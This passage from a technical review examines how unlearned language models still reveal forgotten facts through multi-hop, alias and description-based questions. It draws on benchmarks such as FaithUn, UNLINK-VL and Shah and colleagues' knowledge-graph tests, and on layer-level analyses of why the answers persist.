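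To address the problem, they proposed MUNCH, which checks each step of a question without changing the model's weights. Qian and colleagues later used the original MQuAKE to build questions with six different reasoning structures.

### Chains that start from a famous person

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, always put the unlearned link first in the chain, whereas in MQuAKE it can be anywhere. They took 200 of the most famous people in a ranking by the polling company YouGov and collected facts about them from Wikidata, using 19 relations such as mother, place of birth, sport and country of citizenship. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned these facts into questions. Yang and colleagues then dropped the facts that had no suitable connected questions, which left 664 that a tester can ask a model to forget.

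Each fact also comes with three reworded questions, which the model should fail as well. It should also fail the 1,714 chained questions. It should still correctly answer the last group, 4,671 questions about other people that have the same answers as the target facts. For example, a model that has unlearned which sport LeBron James plays should no longer name the country where "the sport that LeBron James plays" originated, but it should still answer that Kevin Durant plays basketball. The Durant question helps detect methods that only make the word "basketball" less likely.

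Yang and colleagues build a chained question by finding a second triple whose subject is the object of the first. The question names neither the bridge entity nor the final answer. For example, they combine (Hillary Clinton, father, Hugh E. Rodham) and (Hugh E. Rodham, place of birth, Scranton) to ask where Clinton's father was born. As with Mira Tolland's mother, a correct answer doesn't reveal the forgotten name.

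The paper also has a formal criterion. Let $\kappa_f$ be the set of triples behind the questions to forget, and $\kappa_j$ the set of triples behind some other question $q_j$ that the original model answered correctly. Unlearning is faulty if either of these holds:

- $\kappa_f \cap \kappa_j \neq \varnothing$ and the model still answers $q_j$ correctly.
- $\kappa_f \cap \kappa_j = \varnothing$ and the model no longer answers $q_j$ correctly.

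Yang and colleagues call both faults superficial unlearning. Wu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the target fact is gone but the supporting facts remain. The criterion also assigns each question a fixed set of triples, although there may be other ways to answer it. For example, a model that has forgotten who Clinton's father was can reasonably guess that he was American, and the criterion would count this as a fault.

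The best-known illustration has the same weakness. In it, a model has forgotten which country Tom Cruise comes from but can still name the continent his country is in. The case is hypothetical. Yang and colleagues use it to explain their criterion, and Qian and colleagues retell it as an example of leakage. North America would also be a sensible guess for any Hollywood actor.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent with retain training to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, forget Ellen DeGeneres's country of citizenship. They then asked for the currency of that country. The model's score for the correct answer, the US dollar, barely changed, from 0.5756 before unlearning to 0.5757 afterwards. The same method did lower the score on a reworded direct question about a different target, Michael Jordan's place of birth, from 0.5699 to 0.3333, which equals a blind guess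 among three options.

### How well the existing methods did on FaithUn

Gemma unlearned 5% of the facts at a time, or about 33 facts. Yang and colleagues used plain questions for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions with three options for the test. They stopped unlearning once accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to about a third. They argue that multiple choice is a stricter test because the options can prompt an answer the model would not produce unaided. But options also make guessing easier. For the birthplace of Clinton's father, the wrong options are London and Pretoria, and a model that knows only that the family is American can rule out both.

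FaithUn's score for chained questions takes some unpacking. Let $M_f$ be the accuracy on chains that contain a forgotten fact and $M_t$ the accuracy on chains built on other facts, which the model should keep. The score is the average of $100-M_f$ and $M_t$, which can also be written as

$$MA = 50 + \frac{M_t - M_f}{2}$$

The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two groups. A model scores 50 whether it answers every chained question or none of them. Doubling the score's distance from 50 gives the difference in percentage points.

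Before unlearning, Gemma scored 48.67, meaning it was about 3 points better on chains containing a fact to be unlearned than on other chains. After gradient ascent with retain training, it scored 53.21, meaning it was 6 points worse on them. The change was much larger for direct questions. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 4 points below accuracy on other facts before unlearning and 44 points below afterwards, at 34.01% compared with 77.58%. Choi and colleagues' results show a very similar pattern, despite using different models, questions and test format.

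The other existing methods did no better on Gemma. NPO scored 49.50, so it made no useful distinction between the two groups of chains, and RMU scored 53.05. Yang and colleagues' own method, which updates only selected neurons, scored highest, at 58.16.

On two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, the existing methods scored between 47.02 and 55.45. The best score corresponds to a difference of 11 points. Small differences between methods mean little because the test has fewer than 100 chained questions for about 33 forgotten facts, so a few answers can change the score by several points.

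These figures come from the paper's first version, a February 2025 preprint. Yang and colleagues presented a later version at the language processing conference EMNLP that November, and again concluded that existing methods fail to unlearn connected knowledge faithfully. Fluent English speakers checked 800 of the study's generated questions and found no errors, so bad wording is unlikely to explain the result. Guessing is harder to rule out, because neither this study nor Choi and colleagues' compared its results with a retrained baseline.

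### Asking with a name or a photograph

If a model accepts both text and images, users can also begin a chain by showing it a picture of a person instead of typing the name. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with UNLINK-VL, a benchmark of 250 targets, including people, landmarks, films and countries. The researchers kept only targets that both tested model families could recognise from the name and from the picture, so that they would not count a target as forgotten when the model had never known it.

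The model has to forget a set of Wikidata facts about each target. The training passages are short and identify the target either by name or by a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the picture". The test has 11,906 direct questions and 3,398 two-hop questions that start from a target, each in a text version and an image version. The test pictures differ from the training pictures.

Liu and colleagues compare gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and training the model to refuse. They apply each method both by changing all the weights and by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. On Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the two-hop questions before unlearning was 69.7% with names and 66.9% with pictures. After unlearning, it ranged from 50.7% to 65.2%, depending on the method and on whether the researchers used names or pictures.

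The upper end of this range, 65.2%, is poor evidence of leakage. It comes from gradient ascent with LoRA, in a test where the model unlearned from text and then answered questions about pictures. After unlearning, the model still answered 79.0% of the direct questions correctly, down from 82.6%, so the unlearning had little effect even on direct questions.

NPO with all weights changed is more informative because it removed the most. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after unlearning, in per cent. The last column covers direct questions about other entities, which the model should keep answering.

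| Unlearned from, then asked with | Direct | Two-hop | Other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 69.7 → 53.1 | 82.3 → 67.4 |
| Text, pictures | 82.6 → 71.0 | 66.9 → 61.8 | 80.8 → 68.9 |
| Pictures, pictures | 82.6 → 45.2 | 66.9 → 50.7 | 80.8 → 66.1 |
| Pictures, text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 69.7 → 57.8 | 82.3 → 69.8 |

In the first row, the model starts out 15 points less accurate on the two-hop questions than on the direct ones, but after unlearning it is slightly more accurate on them. If two-hop accuracy had fallen in the same proportion as direct accuracy, it would have ended at about 41% instead of 53.1%. Forget quality was 0.41 on the direct questions and 0.24 on the two-hop questions.

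Even the 0.24 may overstate the method's effect on the forgotten knowledge. By the same calculation, the model lost 0.18 of its accuracy on other entities, which it should have kept. UNLINK-VL has no two-hop questions about these entities, so it can't show how much of the drop on chained questions came from general damage. For MQuAKE, Choi and colleagues measure this damage with chains that the model should still answer correctly after unlearning.

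Still, performance on the chains fell more here than in the earlier studies. Phi lost less than one point of probing accuracy on its chains after gradient ascent, while Qwen lost more than 16 points in the first row of the table. The different measures may explain some of this gap. Another possible reason is that Qwen unlearned a whole set of facts about each target, which left fewer neighbouring facts to support a chain starting from that target.

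Liu and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign that the model may recover forgotten knowledge by reasoning through relations. The averages are consistent with this but don't establish it, because direct accuracy after unlearning is still higher than two-hop accuracy in most of their comparisons, and the links that survived unlearning could explain many of the correct answers. To show recovery, a tester would have to count the cases where the model fails a direct question but correctly answers the chained question that depends on it.

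The model also retained more of its accuracy when the two kinds of indirect access were combined. After it unlearned from text, its two-hop accuracy was 53.1% with names but 61.8% with pictures, and the picture accuracy was only 5 points below its starting value. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was tested only with LoRA, and its direct accuracy fell by a slightly smaller proportion than the 8B model's did under the same treatment. Its two-hop accuracy started at 74.5% with names and 71.8% with pictures, and was between 59.4% and 67.3% after unlearning.

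## Can an unlearned answer be reached by describing it indirectly?

An unlearned model will often still give the answer if the user describes it through other entities. Shah and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning, the model averaged 20.1% accuracy on one-hop questions about the forgotten people, 27.0% on two-hop questions and 33.9% on three-hop questions. A correct answer to Shah and colleagues' question about Jack Torrance reveals the forgotten name, whereas FaithUn's chained questions lead away from the forgotten fact.

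### Mapping what the model knows

Shah and colleagues begin with the model as it was before unlearning, because a wrong answer is evidence of forgetting only if the model once knew the right one. They generate varied questions about a person, such as Stephen King, covering ten aspects that include his connections to others, lesser-known facts and controversies. A language model then splits the target model's replies into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). Where possible, it writes each fact in both directions, so that a chain of facts can lead towards King as well as away from him.

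The triples form a knowledge graph, and each newly found entity becomes the subject of further questions. The search is breadth-first, which means that it covers everything one step from King before moving two steps away. Every entity brings in several more, so an unrestricted search would soon become too large. To prevent this, the researchers shrink each level by a constant factor. If the first level has $b_0$ entities and the decay factor is $\alpha$, level $i$ has $b_0\alpha^i$, and the total down to level $d$ is

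$$N = b_0\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

For the people in RWKU, the first level had 57.6 entities on average, and $\alpha$ was 0.8. The formula counts levels from 0, so three levels correspond to $d=2$:

$$N = 57.6 \times \frac{1-0.8^3}{0.2} \approx 140.5$$

The three levels contribute about 57.6, 46.1 and 36.9 entities. The total could not exceed $57.6/0.2 = 288$ at any search depth. Each entity needs at least three calls to a language model, and the number of calls for one person ranged from 228 to 1,942. These calls are made only once per person, because the same graph can be used to test every unlearning method.

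To clean up the triples, the researchers have the target model rate how relevant each one is to King, and they drop generic entries such as "books". They also look for aliases by asking the model whether, for example, "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" are the same, and they merge the two entries if it answers yes with high confidence.

This procedure needs no dataset prepared in advance and works for any entity the model can describe. But nobody checks the replies against an outside source, so the model's mistakes can end up in the graph. The procedure also treats every triple equally, whereas later graphs attach a confidence to each one.

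### From the graph to the questions

A one-hop question comes from a single triple, and longer questions follow a path through the graph. Shah and colleagues sample 100 paths at random for each kind of question, and not every path ends at the forgotten person. Their example of a three-hop question asks who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The answer is Tabitha King. Some of the three-hop score may therefore come from answers that reveal a fact about Stephen King without naming him.

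Shah and colleagues say they keep a question only if the original model can answer it. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) follows the same rule, so its original model scores 100% by definition. Shah and colleagues' original model scored 98.6%, 97.2% and 84.1% on one, two and three hops, so their filter must have been looser. Perhaps it checked the individual facts rather than the full chains. Comparing forget quality instead of raw accuracy accounts for the different starting points.

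Further questions measure whether the model lost knowledge it was meant to keep. One group covers facts directly connected to the forgotten ones, such as the protagonist of *The Shining*, and another covers facts one step further away, such as Torrance's occupation. A third group tests whether the model still understands common relations, for example by asking who Torrance's spouse is.

Nine of the twelve methods are gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone or with one of two kinds of retain training. The other three are task vectors, in-context unlearning and unlearning from logit difference (ULD). In-context unlearning only adds a prompt instruction that the model no longer knows the person. For retain data, Shah and colleagues used the Wikipedia pages linked from each person's own page.

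Each result averages three runs, and each run used two of RWKU's 200 people (1%), so a result covers six people at most. The researchers kept the number small because unlearning too many people at once can ruin the model. With so few people, differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### Accuracy rises with the number of hops

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the twelve methods, and the last row gives the average of all twelve. The right-hand column shows accuracy on facts directly next to the forgotten ones, where a higher score is better.

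| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 69.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 49.7 |
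| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all twelve | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

The original model did worst on three-hop questions, but after unlearning with any of the twelve methods, it did best on them. On average, unlearning reduced the model's ability to answer one-hop questions by about 80% (a forget quality of $1-20.1/98.6$), two-hop questions by 72% and three-hop questions by 60%. A developer who tested only direct questions would therefore overestimate how much the methods had reduced the model's ability to answer indirect ones.

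The result is more surprising because unlearning also damaged neighbouring facts. To get from Jack Torrance to Stephen King, the model should need both the fact about the author and the neighbouring fact about the protagonist. If it had to recall both and lost them independently, its two-hop accuracy would be roughly $0.201 \times 0.617$, or 12%. The actual accuracy was more than twice that.

Still, the leak is smaller than in Choi and colleagues' study, where the models still favoured the right answer for at least about 70% of the chains whose link they had lost. The same calculation on Shah and colleagues' averages gives at least 9% for two hops and 17% for three. Much of this gap is probably due to the measure, since Choi and colleagues checked which answer the model ranked first, while Shah and colleagues had the model write its answer. The calculation is also rougher for Shah and colleagues'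 study, because they sampled the questions for each number of hops separately and did not match each chained question with the direct question about the same fact.

They describe one matched case, in which the unlearned model failed to name the author of *The Shining* when asked directly but named him when the question identified the book by its character Torrance. Based on the activations in this case, they suspect that chained questions take a different path through the model's layers.

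Longer questions may also be easier because each hop adds a clue, such as Torrance's name, that the model associates directly with the answer. Shah and colleagues didn't train a baseline model without the unlearned data, so they can't tell how much such associations contribute.

### The methods that leaked least and most

ULD had the best scores, at 11.2% on one hop and 28.1% on three. Its accuracy more than doubled between the two, so even the most successful method left a large difference. As Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, designed it, ULD trains a small helper model to remember exactly what the main model should forget. The helper produces a score for every possible next word, as the main model does, and ULD subtracts the helper's scores from the main model's:

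$$l_f(Y|X) = l(Y|X;\theta) - \alpha\, l_a(Y|X;\phi)$$

Here $l$ is the main model's scores, $l_a$ is the helper's and $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. Suppose the helper has learned a biography of Isaac Newton. When the user asks what Newton was famous as, both models give "physicist" a high score, and subtracting the helper's scores makes that word less likely. For the same question about Aristotle, the helper should give all words about the same score, so the main model's answer stays the same.

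Ji and colleagues' method, which had the lowest leakage in this test, and in-context unlearning, which had the second lowest, both leave the main model's original weights unchanged. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, they suppress the information without removing it. Anyone with access to those weights could run the main model without Ji and colleagues' helper, or without the in-context unlearning instruction in the prompt. A low score on Shah and colleagues' test is therefore evidence that users can't easily get the answer, but it doesn't show that the model no longer contains it.

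Task vectors leaked the most. Accuracy rose from 28.3% on direct questions to 54.1% on three-hop questions, so forget quality fell from about 71% to 36%. Task vectors also kept the most neighbouring facts, at 77.2%, which suggests that they changed the model less. But weaker unlearning doesn't explain all the differences in leakage. In-context unlearning leaked slightly more than ULD, yet it kept only 34.2% of neighbouring facts, while ULD kept almost as many as task vectors.

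Averaged over all the methods, unlearning lowered the model's accuracy from 98.9% to 61.7% on directly neighbouring facts, from 98.1% to 67.7% on facts one step further away, and from 99.1% to 76.5% on common relations. The losses were greatest close to the forgotten person. Retain training reduced these losses considerably. With NPO, for example, the penalty on drift raised accuracy on neighbouring facts from 47.1% to 69.6%, while three-hop accuracy rose by less than a point.

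### Aliases and descriptions without a name

An alias changes the words in a question without adding a hop. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate entities in their two-hop questions with aliases, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%. The increase is small, but accuracy rose for all twelve methods, and by 5.2 points for task vectors. The original model's accuracy barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.4%, so the aliases didn't make the questions much easier in general. A plausible explanation is that unlearning weakened the model's response to the usual names more than to the aliases.

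Asking the model to work step by step barely changed average accuracy, which went from 27.0% to 26.9%. It might have helped the unlearning, because a model that first writes down *The Shining* then only has to answer a direct question about who wrote it, the kind of question unlearning blocks best. But the researchers only showed the model worked examples in the prompt, and Llama-3.1 is not specially trained for long written reasoning.

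Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of indirect clue in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about people targeted for unlearning using only an alias, a description or a relation to somebody else. They also tried pressure, several turns of conversation and other languages. Across all these questions, they recovered the person 63.89% of the time before unlearning, and between 70.22% and 74.63% of the time after three of the four existing methods they tested.

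Two of those three results are weak evidence of indirect leakage, because the model had hardly forgotten the person and still mentioned their name in more than half of its replies to ordinary prompts. The third result, from ReGLU, is more informative. The name appeared in only 1.52% of replies to ordinary prompts, but the recovery rate with the indirect questions was 72.12%. ReGLU also considerably damaged the model's general language ability. Mahmood and colleagues designed their own method with indirect questions in mind, and it reduced recovery to 20.15%.

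The questions in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) never name the person they are about. Each question describes the person through one fact and asks the model to pick another fact about the same person from several options. The wrong options are facts about people of the same gender and a similar age, so the model can't use gender or age to rule them out. One of the tested models, Qwen3-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers can check whether the forgotten name appears there.

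After NPO with a penalty on drift, the word-overlap score between Qwen's direct answers and the true answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112. On descriptions that left out the person's name, it was still right 64.9% of the time, down from 100%, and the forgotten name appeared in its reasoning 92.2% of the time. The unlearned model had evidently identified the person even in many cases where its final choice was wrong.

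Gradient ascent gave a similar rate, 93.5%, but the direct score only fell to 0.272, so that result is weaker evidence about indirect access. After NPO, accuracy also fell to 75.8% on the questions meant to check for general damage, so only about 11 points of the drop to 64.9% are specific to the forgotten people.

By contrast, Llama-3-8B, which isn't trained to reason in this way, never produced the forgotten name after gradient ascent, but it was so damaged overall that it got fewer than half of the check questions right. Maharjan and Liu conclude that Llama forgot only because unlearning had broken it. Their results suggest that Shah and colleagues' test of step-by-step answers, which didn't use a reasoning model, may underestimate how much written reasoning can reveal.

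### Other models and invented authors

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and IBM's Granite-3.2-8B. They also had Llama forget invented authors from TOFU. The table gives average percentage accuracy across the twelve methods, with forget quality in brackets.

| Model and people | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RWKU | 20.1 (80%) | 27.0 (72%) | 33.9 (60%) |
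| Phi, RWKU | 23.1 (75%) | 30.3 (67%) | 37.3 (52%) |
| Granite, RWKU | 19.8 (80%) | 27.2 (72%) | 32.7 (59%) |
| Llama, TOFU | 20.6 (78%) | 26.8 (69%) | 33.7 (57%) |

The pattern is the same in all four rows. Phi has about half the parameters of the other two models and leaked slightly more, while Granite's results were almost the same as Llama's. Accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell to similar levels, averaging between 59.2% and 61.7%.

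The TOFU result helps with the question of clues because its authors are invented, so the model can't have picked up a loose association between an author and a character during its original training. A retrained baseline could do little more than guess, and it could hardly guess an invented author's name. The three-hop accuracy of 33.7% is therefore stronger evidence of residual knowledge than the similar result for celebrities, although the model could still have guessed some answers other than names, such as a birthplace or a nationality.

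### What the graph misses

The researchers say the main limitation of their method is the difficulty of eliciting the knowledge. A model can produce plenty of information about Stephen King, but its answers are often inconsistent on obscure or highly technical subjects, such as the expert knowledge behind WMDP. They call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because a tester must elicit the knowledge to show that unlearning failed, and some knowledge is hard to elicit even before unlearning. The method is therefore least suited to hazardous knowledge, where a missed leak could do the most harm.

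*Confess What You Know* (2026) found a related problem with ordinary entities: a single query often misses some of what a model knows about them. Shah and colleagues asked many questions about each person, but their graphs still matched only 78.1% of RWKU's test items and 65.9% of TOFU's. The model probably knew the RWKU answers that the graphs missed, because RWKU includes only questions that a closely related Llama model could answer. So the graphs missed about a fifth of the tested knowledge even for some of the most famous people in the world.

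The researchers acknowledge that the graph also varies from one construction to the next, but they don't report how much this changes the scores. Two people testing the same unlearned model could sample different facts and report different levels of leakage. Sharing one graph would make their results comparable, but a developer who knows the graph could tune the unlearning to it.

Leakage is also hard to test for when the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. In MUSE, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the information about them on fan pages, and its replies don't reveal which source a fact came from. Shah and colleagues still tried an adapted version of their test. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the model scored zero, the best possible result, on MUSE's own measures of remembered text and knowledge, but it answered 26.4% of their three-hop questions.

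The figures behind this apparent failure of the older test are hard to reconcile. MUSE's measure of retained knowledge was also zero, which normally means that the model has stopped working, yet the model still answered 65.8% of the questions about neighbouring facts in Shah and colleagues' test. Until somebody explains this difference, the Harry Potter result adds little to the evidence from RWKU and TOFU.

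### The ranking of methods and the level of forgetting

The older benchmarks, RWKU and TOFU, rank the methods in much the same order as Shah and colleagues' new test. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship, was 0.87 between RWKU's forgetting scores and the new test's average over one, two and three hops. For TOFU's forgetting scores, its absolute value was 0.79. Agreement was weaker for retained knowledge, at 0.75 for RWKU and 0.58 for TOFU.

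Some of this agreement arises because the new average includes one-hop questions. But the correlation between one-hop and three-hop scores for the twelve methods on RWKU is even higher, about 0.97. ULD ranks first and task vectors rank last in both. In this experiment, a developer could therefore choose a method fairly safely from direct questions alone, but would underestimate how often that method leaks.

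This conclusion holds for one-hop questions compared with three-hop questions from the same graph, but not for RWKU as a whole. On RWKU's own questions, the twelve methods lowered the average score from 77.3 to about 38, while on the new test they lowered average accuracy from 93.3% to 27.0%. The units differ, because RWKU measures word overlap with the correct answer, but there is no sign that RWKU overstated forgetting.

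The likely reason is that RWKU was already a demanding test. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) included nine kinds of adversarial question, among them aliases and "reverse queries", which give information about the forgotten person and ask for the name. Reverse queries were among the most effective at drawing out forgotten knowledge. The form of a question mattered even without an attack. After Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about a person, it scored 13.4 on ordinary questions but 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

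## Why do chained questions keep working when direct ones stop?

The best-supported explanation is that unlearning often leaves a fact in the model's weights and only makes the model less likely to state it when asked questions like those used in the unlearning. Shah and colleagues propose that direct and chained questions also use different layers of the model, but their evidence comes from a model that had not yet unlearned anything. Models that write out their reasoning can also reach the answer by retrieving the facts one at a time.

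### Stored facts and suppressed answers

Training against a direct question changes whichever weights most easily lower the probability of the answer, and these may not be the weights that hold the fact. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on two seven-billion-parameter models, using DPO and gradient ascent with retain training. Each layer has a feed-forward part that works like a store of vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. The researchers put components of the original model back into the unlearned one and measured how much knowledge returned. According to the summary by Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, unlearning had changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the vectors, and so the stored knowledge, intact.

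*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the target answer, before and after unlearning. The methods tended to produce neurons that lowered this probability, while the neurons that originally raised it still did. If unlearning had erased the fact, those original neurons would have raised the probability less than before.

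Retraining gives more direct evidence. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information about the other facts must still have been in the weights.

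Li and colleagues' linear probes seemed to show the opposite, since they did little better than chance after CUT. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that such probes can miss a lot because they only pick between multiple-choice options. It instead trains a small decoder on each layer of the unlearned model to write out forgotten answers, then tests the decoder on answers it has not seen.

Lee, Kim and Jo measure how much of a fact is gone without training anything. They need three models: the original, the unlearned one and a retrained baseline. They work with hidden states, the activations that a model holds for each word after each layer. While the original model processes a question and its answer, they replace its hidden states at one layer with the baseline's and record the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, $\Delta_l^{base}$. A large drop means that the original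 model's states at layer $l$ carry something the baseline lacks. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's states and record $\Delta_l^{unl}$. The score for one question is

$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{base}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{base}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{unl}}{\Delta_l^{base}} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

where the sums include only layers with $\Delta_l^{base}$ above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the baseline.

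On TOFU, a small Llama model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.076 on average. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on all other types, such as names and book titles. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a book title, so in that case the training changes only the output.

Other methods removed more. With the settings that did best on the usual tests, gradient ascent with retain training scored 0.515, NPO 0.619, and DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer 0.686. All three fell short of 0.77, the score that best separated models trained with the forgotten data from models trained without it, but they did much more than change the wording of a reply. The degree of suppression therefore depends on the method.

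Suppression explains why a question can succeed just because it differs from those used in unlearning. It also fits the finding that aliases and fill-in-the-blank sentences draw out forgotten facts, although neither adds a hop. It is less clear why three-hop questions leak more than two-hop ones, though each hop may take the question further from the wording that the model learned not to answer. None of these experiments compared the amount of stored knowledge with the leakage through chained questions in the same model. A loose comparison across studies shows no clear link. DPO leaked more than NPO in Shah and colleagues' test but scored slightly higher for erasure in Lee, Kim and Jo's. The two studies used different models and settings, so this doesn't rule out a link.

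### How a model answers two hops without writing anything

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The hidden state of the last token determines the next token. If a model answers a two-hop question immediately, it has to find both facts in a single pass through the layers.

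In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated how this happens with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could complete from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

To see when the model finds each entity, they used *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a technique that gets a language model to translate a hidden state into text. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves the hidden state of one token at one layer. The model then processes an unrelated second prompt, in this case short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by an "x". When the model reaches the "x", the researcher replaces the hidden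 state of the "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the saved state had enough information to identify him.

When Ghandeharioun and colleagues read out a model's intermediate states at the last word of "Alexander the Great", they got Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and only then Alexander. They note that the layers after the replacement can add information, so a successful description shows what the model can work out from the state, which may be more than the state contained.

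Biran and colleagues saved the states of the last token of "Imagine", where the first hop ends, and the last token of the whole prompt. They also blocked attention between these two tokens, over seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The failures are cases where the model got both facts right separately but got the two-hop question wrong.

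| Stage | Correct answers: cases, mean layer | Failures: cases, mean layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity appears at the end of the first hop | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Information reaches the last token | 78%, layer 10.2 | 83%, layer 7.5 |
| Answer appears at the last token | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

When the model succeeds, it typically identifies Lennon in the early layers, passes the information to the end of the prompt in the next few layers, and then finds Ono. When it fails, it tends to identify the bridge entity later, after much of the information has already been passed on. The percentages are well below 100, and Biran and colleagues expect that other routes exist.

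The second hop takes place in later layers, which may lack the necessary fact even if earlier layers hold it. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that the model processed it again. This corrected up to 47% of the failures for Llama-3-8B and 66% for the most responsive model. These figures are generous because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair gave the right answer. Still, they suggest that a model can answer a direct question about a fact but fail to use that fact as the second step of a chain.

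### Do direct and chained questions use different layers?

Shah and colleagues hypothesize that knowledge leaks because unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model resolves direct questions, and chained questions can avoid the damage. They used Patchscopes to compare how the model processed the prompt "The author of The Shining is" and one that identified the book by its character Jack Torrance. The model resolved direct questions mostly in the middle layers. With the two-hop question, it identified *The Shining* in layers 1 to 11 and Stephen King in layers 12 to 32.

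Shah and colleagues ran this analysis on the model before unlearning, so it shows how the intact model reaches the answer, not which path survives unlearning. They call the result only a "candidate explanation" in their analysis, though they state it more confidently in the abstract.

Even for the intact model, this account does not settle the main claim. Layers 1 to 11 and 12 to 32 together make up the whole model, so the middle layers used for direct questions must overlap with those used for chained ones. In addition, Patchscopes shows where an entity first becomes available in the model, which may not be where the model stores the fact linking that entity to another.

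Two results from models after unlearning fit the hypothesis poorly. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning* found the main changes in the final layers, but the answer to a chained question also has to pass through those layers. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), the correct answer re-emerged in the middle layers of a Llama model after unlearning, where Shah and colleagues expect the damage. Suppression could explain both results. If the altered coefficients respond to the form of a direct question, the final layers might block the answer when the question is direct and let it through when the question takes another form.

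Biran and colleagues' work also suggests that chained questions should be more fragile than direct ones. If later layers often lack facts that earlier layers have, a model should lose a two-hop answer at least as easily as a direct one. The hypothesis works only if the later layers have their own usable copy of the fact about King and unlearning misses it.

A researcher could test this by comparing leakage when the same forgotten fact is the first hop and when it is the second. In the question about Torrance, the forgotten fact is the second hop, so the model should retrieve it in the later layers. In FaithUn's questions, such as the one about the birthplace of Hillary Clinton's father, it is the first hop, so the model should retrieve it in the early layers. Yang and colleagues found that these questions also still work after unlearning. A large difference in leakage between the two positions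 would support an explanation based on layers, while a small one would favour suppression.

Researchers would have to intervene in an unlearned model to establish which path it uses. They could start with Biran and colleagues' method and block attention between the end of the first hop and the end of the question. If the model then stops naming King, it was probably reaching the answer through *The Shining*. If it still names him, it may be using a shortcut that links Torrance directly to King.

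They could also restore the original weights a few layers at a time to see which layers bring back the direct answer, which should be the middle ones if Shah and colleagues' hypothesis is right. The opposite test would use TOFU's invented authors, for whom a retrained baseline is available. While the unlearned model answers a chained question, they would replace its hidden states in the later layers with the baseline's. If the answer depends on a copy of the fact that survives in those layers, the model should no longer be able to give it. Lee, Kim and Jo's score works on a similar principle, but they have applied it only to short factual answers and describe multi-step reasoning as an open question.

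In these experiments, the hidden state should be inserted into a model that never learned the fact. *TULIP* (2026) points out that if the receiving model already knows the fact, its remaining layers may supply the answer, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the state carried it. *TULIP* also found that the layer at which a model has formed the forgotten answer varies widely between inputs, so an average such as "the middle layers" may describe few individual questions well.

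### How often models can chain facts silently

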